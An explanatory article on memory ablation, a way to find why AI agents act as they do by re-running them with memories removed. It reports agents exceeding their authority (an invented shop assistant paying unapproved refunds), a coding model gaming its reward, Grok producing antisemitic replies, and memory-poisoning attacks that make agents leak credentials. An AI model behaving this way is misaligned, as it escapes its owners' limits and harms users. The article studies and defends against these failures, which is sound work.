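# Re-running AI agents with parts of their past removed: memory ablation and the attribution of changed behaviour

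## What is an agent's past, and why re-run the agent without part of it?

Memory ablation is a method for finding out why an AI agent behaves as it does. An investigator restores the agent to a recorded moment, takes out one piece of its past, such as a stored memory or an old conversation, and lets it act again. If the agent then behaves differently from the way it behaves with its past intact, the missing piece had something to do with it. ("Ablation" is the engineers' word for removing one part of a system to see what changes.)

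An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads some input, chooses an action such as sending an email or running a program, and receives the result. A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, but a stateful agent keeps information that affects its later behaviour. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes the agent's loop in two steps. The agent first chooses an action based on its current input, its goals and what it reads from memory. It then updates the memory with what it did and what happened as a result. Each entry can therefore affect later actions, and through them later entries. Du warns that a single bad entry can keep causing harm for many steps.

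### Where an agent keeps its past

In an invented example, a bicycle shop uses an assistant to answer customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. The owner has told it to ask before refunding more than €100.

On Monday a customer complains about a cracked helmet that cost €140. The owner is in a hurry and tells the assistant to refund this one without checking. At first that instruction is only in the current context, the text the model processes when it produces a reply. The context lasts as long as the session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, starts with a fresh context.

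The software around the assistant has meanwhile saved a record that the owner approved a €140 refund without review. It keeps the record in a memory store, a collection of text outside the model. When a customer writes about a broken pump on Tuesday, a search rates the helmet record as relevant, and the software inserts it into the context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT also stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory. Removing Monday from the shop assistant's past likewise means removing at least the conversation and the saved record.

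On Wednesday evening the assistant writes up what it has learned. One note reads, "The owner prefers quick refunds, so do not hold them up with questions." The owner never said that. The assistant has turned a one-off exception into a rule. This mistake is realistic, as *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models which distil lessons from experience often drop the conditions under which a lesson held. Anthropic's Claude Code keeps similar notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session.

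On Thursday night the vendor trains the model on the week's conversations, counting a customer's thanks as a reward, and installs the result. The training changes the model's weights, which are its learned numerical parameters. The coding-tool company Cursor has trained its model Composer in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting billions of tokens of user interaction, turning users' responses into reward signals, and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. At one point Composer learned, through changes to its weights rather than from any stored text, to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it had not written.

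On Friday a customer asks for €120 back on a worn chain, and the assistant pays without asking anyone.

The owner wants to know why. Perhaps something changed the assistant during use, whether Monday's instruction, the record of it, the note or the new weights. Or perhaps the released model always tended to give way to insistent customers, and Friday's customer was the first insistent one. Both could also be true, if the model already had this tendency and the note was enough to make it give way. The remedy depends on the answer. If the tendency came with the model, deleting the note may help this shop, but every other business that uses the model still has the problem.

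### What a log leaves open

The log of Friday's session, a step-by-step record of what the agent read and did, is not enough to tell whether the note led to the refund. It would show the note in the context and the refund a few lines later even if the note had made no difference.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. The paper raises this objection to a large body of work in which a person or a model reads finished logs and names the cause of each failure. One of its examples is MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure modes drawn from 150 logs. MAST's own makers report that agents' failures to verify their work are also frequent in successful runs.

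Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran into the difficulty with data they analysed themselves. They asked which channel carried the successful attacks in ActBench, a corpus of 24,000 recorded runs in which attackers try to lead agents into unsafe actions. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of all the test cases they could label used that channel. After they adjusted for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio between the channels was 1.15, where 1 means no difference. Its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show an effect in either direction.

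Even when the log contains the decisive step, that step is hard to identify. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, consists of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated by experts. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and a later method reached 36.2% on steps. Better methods would raise these scores, but the scores measure agreement with experts who had only the logs to go on.

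*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example similar to the bicycle shop. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund stands out in the log, but it only carried out the decision made in the step before.

### The same agent with a different past

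The alternative is to change the suspected cause and see what happens. The factual run is what the agent did with its original history. A counterfactual run starts from the same point, but the investigator intervenes by setting one variable by hand and then lets the agent respond. Shah lists five interventions on an agent's run: drawing a decision again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and swapping the model. Memory ablation is a form of editing the history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask that the two histories differ only in the respect that the explanation names and that everything else about the restored state stay the same.

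A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one run each way settles little. The comparison is between probabilities:

effect of memory m = P(behaviour | history) − P(behaviour | history with m removed)

Suppose the investigator restores the shop's assistant to Friday morning many times with its past intact, and it pays the €120 without asking in 80% of the runs. She then deletes Wednesday's note and restores the assistant the same number of times, and it pays without asking in 30%. The effect of the note is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which means that in that situation it raises the probability of an unapproved refund by 50 percentage points. Something else causes the unapproved refunds that remain after the deletion, and the candidates still include the helmet record, Thursday's training and the model as first released.

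The investigator has to set up runs to measure both terms in the formula. Sorting old logs into sessions with and without a memory gives a different quantity. The shop's software retrieves the helmet record mostly when a customer wants money back, and in other sessions there is usually no refund to issue. Sessions with the record would therefore show more unapproved refunds even if the record had no influence.

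The result also depends on what the investigator leaves in place. *MemCredit* (2026), a method for web agents, starts both runs from the same snapshot and keeps every other memory, in the same order. It therefore treats the result as specific to the agent's state, the model, the other memories present and how far ahead one measures, not as a fixed property of the memory. *ConMem* (2026) compares an answer produced with one memory against an answer produced with none, and withholds the earlier conversation from both. The two designs could give different numbers for the shop's note without either being wrong, because the first measures the note's effect alongside the other memories and the second measures its effect without them.

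The effect of a memory can be negative. Zhang and colleagues took 33 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had the model repeatedly rewrite its lessons from earlier puzzles. Without memory, it succeeded on 58.5% of attempts, averaged over ten runs. With lessons that had been rewritten ten times, it succeeded on 38.5%, so the effect of the memory on success was −20 percentage points. Because this comparison removes the whole memory at once, it doesn't show which lessons lowered the success rate.

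### Grok's instructions, July 2025

The simplest real case involves only lines of text in a model's context, with no memory store. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler.

The first explanation was based on the order of events. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from a line added the weekend before to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The line instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI had removed the line on the 8th.

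Late that Friday xAI gave a different account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that a software update began adding obsolete instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. The company wrote that it had "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits," and it named three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply just like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo any hatred already in the thread.

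The Dutch page *groks instructies* reposts xAI's full thread, including all eleven added instructions. xAI deleted them and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that the problem was gone.

xAI did not publish how many times it ran each version, or how often Grok produced offensive replies with and without a given line. It also did not say whether it removed the three lines one at a time or together. Three lines allow eight combinations of present and absent, and eleven allow 2,048. An instruction to match the tone of a thread might do little harm until another line licenses offence, and xAI's account gives no way to tell. The final simulation does not help with this, because it followed the removal of all eleven lines and so supports blaming the set, not the three. Nor did xAI say whether it had tested the line that the press first suspected.

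Outsiders could not easily fill the gaps. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the line about offending people does not appear in the system prompt history xAI had published.

xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which is more than ablating instructions can establish. It reported no test in which it kept the lines and changed the model, and a model with other training might have read the same three lines and stayed civil. PolitiFact pointed to Grok's training material as well as its instructions, and The Decoder observed that xAI disclosed little about the training. If one takes xAI's word for its results, they show that the three lines made a difference to that model in the conditions xAI tested.

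### Two meanings of "replay"

*MAPLE* (2026) compares types of memory and describes text memory as open to inspection, correction and deletion, so an investigator can edit it directly. A change in the weights cannot be deleted like a line of text. Tracing it requires training-data attribution, which estimates how a model would differ if particular training inputs had been absent or had counted for less.

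"Replay" means nearly opposite things in research on agents and research on training data. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agents' failures, the investigator restores a recorded state and changes one step, and the same agent then continues by itself, so everything after the change is new. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) uses "replay" to mean running an altered learner through the same recorded sequence of later data.

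Suppose the bicycle shop's vendor had updated the assistant's weights every night, and the investigator wanted to know how Monday's conversation changed Friday's model. She could leave Monday's conversation out of the training and keep the recorded conversations from Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday unchanged. Or she could leave it out and let the resulting assistant deal with Tuesday's customers. That assistant might refuse a refund that the original paid, the customer might write back angrily, and that exchange would go into Tuesday night's training in place of the recorded one.

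The first procedure is *fixed-log replay*. The second is a *re-run*, which restores an agent to a recorded state and lets it act again, with or without an edit. Rege shows that the distinction disappears when later data do not depend on the learner, as with an ordinary fixed training set. An agent's later data do depend on it, because its replies affect what people write to it next.

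## How is an agent re-run with a memory removed or edited?

Re-running an agent takes six steps: recording the original run, restoring the agent to the moment before an action, changing one item in its past, letting it continue, scoring the outcome and repeating the process. In the bicycle shop, the assistant is restored to the moment on Friday after it has read the email about the worn chain and before it replies.

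### Recording the run

The investigator can restore only what the software saved. Shah treats the agent's state as all the input it had when it chose an action: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the complete message history. A summary of the conversation is not enough, because it may omit a sentence that influenced the agent's choice. For an agent with a memory store, the record also needs the text of each retrieved memory, in the order the agent read them.

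*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements that a record of an agent's run must meet before anyone can work out which step caused a decision. The record must include the inputs and outputs of every step, including tool results. If a tool read something that changes, such as a stock level, the record must include the value and when it was read. It must also include the exact model version and details of the software and hardware that ran it, because the same model can produce different text on a different setup. Finally, it must include the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, and the source of the random numbers used for each pick.

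Most of this takes few resources to record. Designers can save the source of the random numbers with almost no overhead if they plan for it, but nobody can recover it later if they don't. The probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word at every step take the most resources to save. Mahale says the estimates are still possible without them, but less precise. Mahale derived the list from what the calculations need, and no company has yet tried to record everything on it.

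The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but a July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Mahale points out that the Act sets no minimum content for these logs except for remote biometric identification, and that companies need to keep them for only six months.

### Restoring the moment before the action

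The investigator can load a saved copy of the agent and its environment, or she can repeat the recorded actions from the beginning. *ReplayRCA* uses the second, longer method. Before changing anything, its software repeats every recorded action and checks that each tool's output matches the original byte for byte. The check works because ReplayRCA's test environments always respond in the same way to the same actions.

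In a live shop, orders change between Friday and the day of the investigation, and the assistant could send the customer another €120 each time the investigator restarts it. Shah uses stand-in tools that return prepared results, and leaves real tools with side effects to others. Mahale proposes that designers label each tool by whether it is safe to repeat, and that the software record every refusal to run one. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on agents' costs and results, add that a text log cannot reconstruct hidden state or outside services that have since changed. The investigator needs snapshots and random seeds (the numbers that fix a sequence of random draws) for those.

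Restoration can also fail unnoticed. Shah proposes reporting how often the restored agent repeats the recorded action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp observe that Shah gives no such figure for the method. They ask investigators to measure the quality of the restoration instead of assuming it, and to set the passing threshold in advance.

### Choosing what to change

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, offers the five interventions mentioned earlier. Each would test a different explanation of Friday's refund.

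| Intervention | What the investigator would do in the shop | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw an action | Let the assistant choose again with nothing changed | How much the outcome varies from that step on |
| Force an action | Make the assistant write to the owner first | Whether asking would have stopped the refund |
| Replace an observation | Have the order lookup return a chain that is three years old | Whether the order details mattered |
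| Edit the context | Take out Wednesday's note | Whether the note mattered |
| Swap the model | Put back the weights from before Thursday's training | Whether the training mattered |

Shah resamples each step of a failed run in turn to find the last step where a new choice could still have prevented the failure. Shah has tested this method only on simple artificial processes with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

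A memory can be deleted either from the logged context or from the store the agent searches. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *MemAudit*, a method for finding harmful memories after an incident. Their question-answering agent's logs listed the retrieved memories, so they could cut one from the context and leave the others as they were. Their shopping agent's logs had no such list, so they deleted the memory from the store and ran the search again, which can let another memory take its place. If one does, the re-run compares the deleted memory with its replacement rather than with having no memory in its place.

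Mahale avoids removal, arguing that taking out a step puts the system in a state it would not normally encounter. This objection seems weaker for memories than for steps, because the shop's assistant could easily have gone through the week without writing Wednesday's note.

An investigator who suspects only part of a memory can neutralize the memory by rewriting it to remove that part and keep the rest. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the rewriting. They prompted it to remove unsafe instructions, keep harmless facts and useful procedures, and add nothing new. They discarded every case where the rewrite left the suspected content in place or damaged the rest.

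How the shop's note is rewritten affects what the investigator can conclude. A cautious rewrite might keep the statement that the owner prefers quick refunds and drop the instruction not to delay them with questions. If the assistant still paid without asking, the investigator could not rule out the note as the cause, because that preference alone might be enough to prompt the payment.

Deletion and neutralization can both leave the agent with less text, which might change its behaviour regardless of what the text said. The investigator can avoid this by substituting a harmless memory of similar length and form, such as a note about when the owner restocks inner tubes. *StreamFlow* (2026) applies this idea to a model that answers questions about videos. It swaps in the memory of a different video and keeps the question, the images and the amount of memory the same, so that only the content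 of the memory differs. The replacement has to be harmless because, if details from the wrong video mislead the model, the result will partly reflect the damage done by the new memory.

### Continuing, scoring and repeating

After the edit, the investigator must decide how far to let the agent run. TraceElephant, a method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, checks the next three steps. Pan and colleagues run the agent to the end of the task, which takes longer but catches harm that appears late. For example, if an assistant looks up an order and then makes a harmful refund, a test that stopped after the lookup would miss the refund.

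Shah and Mahale both prefer scoring with a fixed rule to scoring with a language model judge, because the judge's own variation would get mixed up with the agent's. For example, a rule could check whether a refund above €100 went out without an approval on file.

The investigator then needs re-runs in which she restores the agent with its past intact. *ReplayRCA* runs five continuations with a changed action and five with the original one, restored through the same procedure. Without the unchanged runs, she could mistake the effect of restarting the agent, or chance, for the effect of her edit.

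### Testing each memory before the agent acts

Pan and colleagues study what they call memory drift, in which a misleading or malicious memory changes what an agent does and how its task ends. In their example, an agent books a flight after retrieving five memories. One scores high on common warning signs, such as unusual wording, but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses the address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Only neutralizing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak.

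To find such memories, they restore the agent to its state before each action and let it finish the task with its memories intact. Then, for each retrieved memory in turn, they return to the same state, neutralize only that memory and let the agent finish again. Their agents retrieve four memories at a time, so each action takes five runs. All five use the same model, tool state, surroundings and random seed.

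They compare each edited run with the original on four yes-or-no points, which together make up the memory drift score:

- Action change: the agent's next action differs in the tool it uses, the details it supplies or the way it organises its calls.
- Attack removal: an attack succeeds with the original memory and fails with the neutralized one.
- Violation removal: the agent breaks a rule with the original memory but not with the neutralized one.
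- Task recovery: the agent fails the user's task with the original memory and completes it with the neutralized one.

The last three points count only improvements. They stay at zero if neutralizing a memory makes the agent fail a task it had completed, so the score can show that a memory did harm but not that it helped. Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and record a change on a point if it appears in at least two.

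Five runs before every action, let alone fifteen, would be too slow for a live service, so the researchers used the scores to train a predictor. It is a 7-billion-parameter language model with four outputs, one for each point. It receives the task, the agent's steps so far and the retrieved memories, but nothing that happens afterwards. If its highest estimate for a memory reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites that memory before the agent reads it. The whole process adds about 1.5 seconds to a task, while direct re-runs take roughly 20 times as long.

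AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the predictor picks out the memories that cause drift. The predictor ranks the memories from most to least likely to cause drift. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of memories checked so far that cause drift, and recall is the share of all drift-causing memories found so far. The curve plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of drift-causing memories in the list. When these are rare, a low score can still be far better than chance.

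Pan and colleagues compared the predictor with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which they asked to estimate the risk of each memory from the same information. Claude Opus 5 did best of the three when it also had some solved examples. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent:

| Benchmark | Random ranking | Claude Opus 5 with examples | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
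| MINJA | 0.0642 | 0.3694 | 0.4993 |
| AgentPoison | 0.1063 | 0.4768 | 0.6139 |
| MPBench | 0.0412 | 0.1297 | 0.2415 |

The predictor had an advantage because it trained on many re-runs from the same kinds of task, while the general models had only a few examples. The result shows that re-runs contain information that a strong model does not readily get from reading, but a general model with the same training might do as well.

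A predictor with a score of 0.2415 also makes many errors. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless memories in MPBench, it catches 55% of the ones that cause drift. About 41 of every 1,000 memories cause drift, so the predictor would correctly flag about 23 memories and wrongly flag about 96.

False alarms do limited damage because the software rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it. On Mem2ActBench, a set of tasks that depend on memory, the filter cut the success rate of one type of attack from 46.7% to 5.3%. The agent's completion rate on its intended tasks also rose from 47.7% to 77.3%.

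On AgentPoison, training the predictor on three repetitions of the re-runs instead of one raised its score from 0.58 to 0.61, and a fourth and fifth added nothing. On MPBench, withholding the agent's earlier steps from the predictor lowered its score from 0.2415 to 0.1423. The danger of a memory evidently depends on what the agent is doing when it reads the memory, which a check of the memory's text alone would miss. Because Pan and colleagues edit one memory at a time, their scores miss memories that do harm only in combination.

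### Finding the responsible memories after the harm

Tan and colleagues begin with harm that has already happened. They run a compromised agent on a set of tasks and collect the harmful outcomes. For each one, they delete one retrieved memory at a time, run the agent again and calculate an influence score:

influence of memory m = harm in the recorded run − harm in the re-run without m

Harm is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. In the shopping tests, for example, it is 1 only if the agent buys the attacker's product. Since Tan and colleagues examine only harmful cases, the first term is always 1. A memory therefore scores 1 if the harm disappears without it and 0 if the harm remains. Tan and colleagues add up each memory's scores over all the cases. The formula includes no unedited re-runs, so if an agent happens to behave better on a second attempt, the deleted memory appears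 to have caused the harm.

No memory is permanently deleted until every memory has been scored. If the first suspect were removed immediately, later searches would return different memories, and the remaining scores would be computed on a different store. The result would then depend on the order of the cases.

They combine the influence score, weighted at 60%, with a measure of how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects, weighted at 40%. They then delete the memories with the highest combined scores and run all the tasks again.

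With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the deletions reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 0% in question answering and from 83.3% to 0% in simulated online shopping. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74.0% and 87.3%, so the improvement came from which memories were deleted, not how many. The results for a DeepSeek model are less clear, because the main comparison gives an attack success rate of 10% in question answering after the deletions, while another table gives 0% for what appears to be the same test.

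Re-runs alone did not reduce the attack success rate to zero. When Tan and colleagues ranked memories only by influence, 32.0% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded in question answering and 48.3% in shopping. Ranking only by contradiction left 46.0% and 47.2%. When they combined the two but gave influence 40% or 80% of the total weight instead of 60%, between 29% and 36% of the attacks succeeded. An auditor would not know the right weight for an unfamiliar agent beforehand, so the zero rates are probably the best the method can do.

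The method also stops working when harmful memories are common. In question answering with GPT-4o, it eliminated the attack when they made up 20% of the store, but after the deletions the attack still succeeded 60% of the time at 25% and 90% of the time at 50%. In shopping, the method worked at 15% and failed at 24%, where 86.7% of attacks succeeded. If several memories influence the agent in the same way, the others still produce the behaviour when one is deleted, so each appears harmless when tested alone. The contradiction measure also fails, because harmful memories that agree with one another no longer stand out. In such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of the store.

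### Asking a model to read the transcript

Asking a language model to read the transcript and say what went wrong would take much less computation than re-running the agent. Who&When, the benchmark of failure logs described earlier, tests this approach. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Naming the right agent is easier, since a method that picks the wrong step still gets credit if the same agent took both steps.

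Even at the better of the two step scores given earlier, nearly two out of three answers are wrong. Mahale does not rely on the benchmark's headline accuracy because it averages four different test settings, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Reading the log is a weak substitute for re-running the agent, because the log does not show what the agent would have done without the suspected cause. In the flight-booking example, a reader looking for odd wording would have blamed a harmless memory.

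A transcript is still useful for deciding what to re-run. *REFLECT*, a method for locating errors in agents' runs, first reads the transcript to find a suspect step. It then re-runs the agent with a correction and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. On four benchmarks it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to read the transcript. An investigator with a hundred memories to check and money for only ten re-runs could work the same way.

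### Cheaper estimates

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do not let the agent act again at all. They take the action that it took and calculate how probable the model finds that action given different histories. They feed the history to the model piece by piece and note where the probability jumps. Then they take the piece that caused the jump and test its sentences one at a time with two quantities:

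drop = log P(action | history) − log P(action | history without the sentence)

hold = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | history)

A large drop means the action depended on the sentence, and a high hold means the sentence was almost enough by itself to produce the action. Qian and colleagues add the two and rank the sentences by the total.

Suppose the shop's assistant gives Friday's refund a probability of 0.8 with its full history, 0.4 without Wednesday's note and 0.2 with only the note. Using natural logarithms, the drop is 0.69 and the hold is −1.39, for a total of about −0.7. The total is meaningful only when compared with the totals of other sentences. A sentence with a total of −3, for example, would be a less likely explanation than the note.

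One of the eight test cases concerns a family finance assistant that strongly favors frugality. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive laptop and later reports that the laptop helped earn $800. When the user then asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends it. The method traces the recommendation to the user's report and ranks the sentence about the $800 first, so this one success had apparently overridden the assistant's caution about spending.

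To check the rankings, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action, and kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a method that uses only the drop. This measures agreement with human judgement on a few cases, not whether the agent would have acted differently. The calculation also ignores everything the agent read or wrote between the piece being tested and the action.

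A text can have its effect through those intermediate steps. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. The passage does not mention her party, so it does not answer the question on its own, but it gave the agent a name to search for, and the next search found the answer.

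To find out how common this is, they deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the rest of the search. They scored the effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns the agent needed. Separately, they gave a model the question with each passage by itself and measured how much the answer improved. Over 23,322 observations, the correlation between the two scores was −0.026, so in this test a passage's usefulness on its own barely predicted its effect on the agent.

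Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the observations as "bridge" evidence, which helped the agent but not the stand-alone reader. They warn against treating this as a separate discovery. Only 3.3% of the passages helped the reader, so about 35.6% would fall in that category even if the two scores were unrelated. They also repeated the comparison with search-engine rankings in place of the reader's scores, and again found almost no correlation.

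The correlation could also be near zero because the scores from the re-runs are mostly noise. The researchers turned off random word choice, but they did not measure how much the agent's searches varied between re-runs when they deleted nothing. A separate result supports their account. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages.

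They studied search results, but a stored memory could work the same way. A record that mentions only a customer's name might lead the shop's assistant to look up an old order and find grounds for a refund there. An investigator who removed only the memories that mention refunds would never test that record.

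## What does a re-run measure when the agent behaves randomly?

If an investigator restores the shop's assistant to Friday morning twice and changes nothing, it may pay the customer the first time and write to the owner the second. Suppose she then deletes Wednesday's note and the assistant asks for approval. The deletion may have caused the request, or the assistant might have asked in that run anyway.

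### Where the variation comes from

The best-known source of variation is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text.

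Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model give the same output each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

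The split begins with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. The lab found that a model's arithmetic repeats exactly as long as the server handles the same requests together, although many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server normally combines requests from many users into a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size, so the same request can get a different answer when more people are using the server. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

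The lab fixed this by rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request that needed reproducible output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

Reproducible serving has since become faster. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast software and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. Its method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the reproducible modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Without this kind of protection, changing only the load on an SGLang server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Only the server's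 operator can install the method, so it does not help an investigator who reaches the model through a vendor's interface.

Shah observed that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, repeats itself exactly. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this can fail when the server reuses earlier computation. Servers usually save their intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when the next request starts with the same text. This saves a lot of work with agents, which resend their whole history at every step. The study ran 80 multi-step tool tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched on every token in all ten configurations. Turning reuse on changed what the agent did in 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration.

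Deleting a memory changes the text from that point on, so the server has to recompute everything after it, while the unedited run may still use saved results. The two runs could then differ even if the memory was irrelevant, and an investigator could mistake that difference for an effect of the memory. If she controls the server, she can turn off the reuse of saved results for both runs.

Tools and retrieval vary too. A lookup can fail or return an old stock level, and an agent that words its search differently may retrieve different memories. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separates the tools' share of the variation from the rest. Sakib fixes a schedule of tool failures, runs the agent several times under it, and then repeats this under other schedules:

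luck share = variance between schedules ÷ total variance

Sakib studies how to compare runs during training, but an investigator who simulates the agent's tools can use the same calculation. If the luck share is 0.4, giving both runs in a pair the same tool failures removes 40% of the variance in the difference between them, provided the edit doesn't change how the agent handles failures. She should draw a new schedule of failures for each pair, or her result will apply only to one schedule.

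A fixed random seed makes only the sampling repeatable. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the arithmetic needs its own remedy.

### How small differences grow

A different word can matter more in an agent's tool call than in a chatbot's answer, because it can change the result the tool returns, and every later step builds on that result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs of programming agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An agent's benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task counted. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the first difference typically appeared between the first and fourth of about ten requests.

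Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured how much two runs diverge after an edit. Their agent, based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, carried out tasks on live websites and picked each action from a list. They removed the action it had picked at the start and let it continue. The agent chose the same action in the edited and original runs in only 28.1% of cases one step later, 22.2% two steps later and 27.3% three steps later. After one step, the pages reached in the two runs had 52% of their words in common.

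This edit is harsher than removing a memory, because it immediately forces the agent to do something else. Aghzal and colleagues also don't report how often two unedited runs agree, so nobody can tell how much of the divergence came from the edit rather than from chance or changes to the websites.

### The noise floor

Unedited re-runs would supply the missing figure, the noise floor, which is how much their results differ from one another. If unedited runs of the web agent agreed on 30% of their actions, 28.1% agreement after an edit would be almost no evidence that the edit changed the agent's behaviour, but it would be strong evidence if unedited runs agreed on 95%.

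When she compares rates, the gap that chance alone can produce depends on the number of runs. Suppose the shop's assistant pays without asking in 80% of unedited runs. Two groups of 20 such runs can easily differ by 20 percentage points, and about one comparison in twenty would show a gap of more than 25. A drop from 80% to 60% after she deletes the note would therefore be weak evidence that the note mattered. With 200 runs in each group, about one comparison in twenty would show a gap of more than 8 points. She should also alternate edited and unedited runs instead of finishing one group first, because server load changes during the day and could affect the results.

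Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the measured noise floor. This rule matters most when the investigator draws conclusions from single pairs of runs, because more runs can make it possible to distinguish a small difference in rates from noise.

### How many runs are enough

Statisticians can calculate the number of runs in advance. For each group, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

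p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the investigator wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rates are p₁ and p₂.

To tell a rate of 0.30 from a rate of 0.20, she needs 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 runs per group. Detecting the shop's drop from 0.8 to 0.3, which is five times as large, takes only about 12 runs per group. Testing ten memories for a difference of 0.10 would take 2,900 edited runs and 290 unedited ones, before any correction for making ten comparisons.

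Studies with far fewer runs can easily blame the wrong memory. Pan and colleagues, for example, count a change if it appears in two of three pairs of runs. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time whether or not a certain memory is present, and all the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds with the memory and fails without it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each pair. The chance of seeing this in at least two pairs out of three is

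3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

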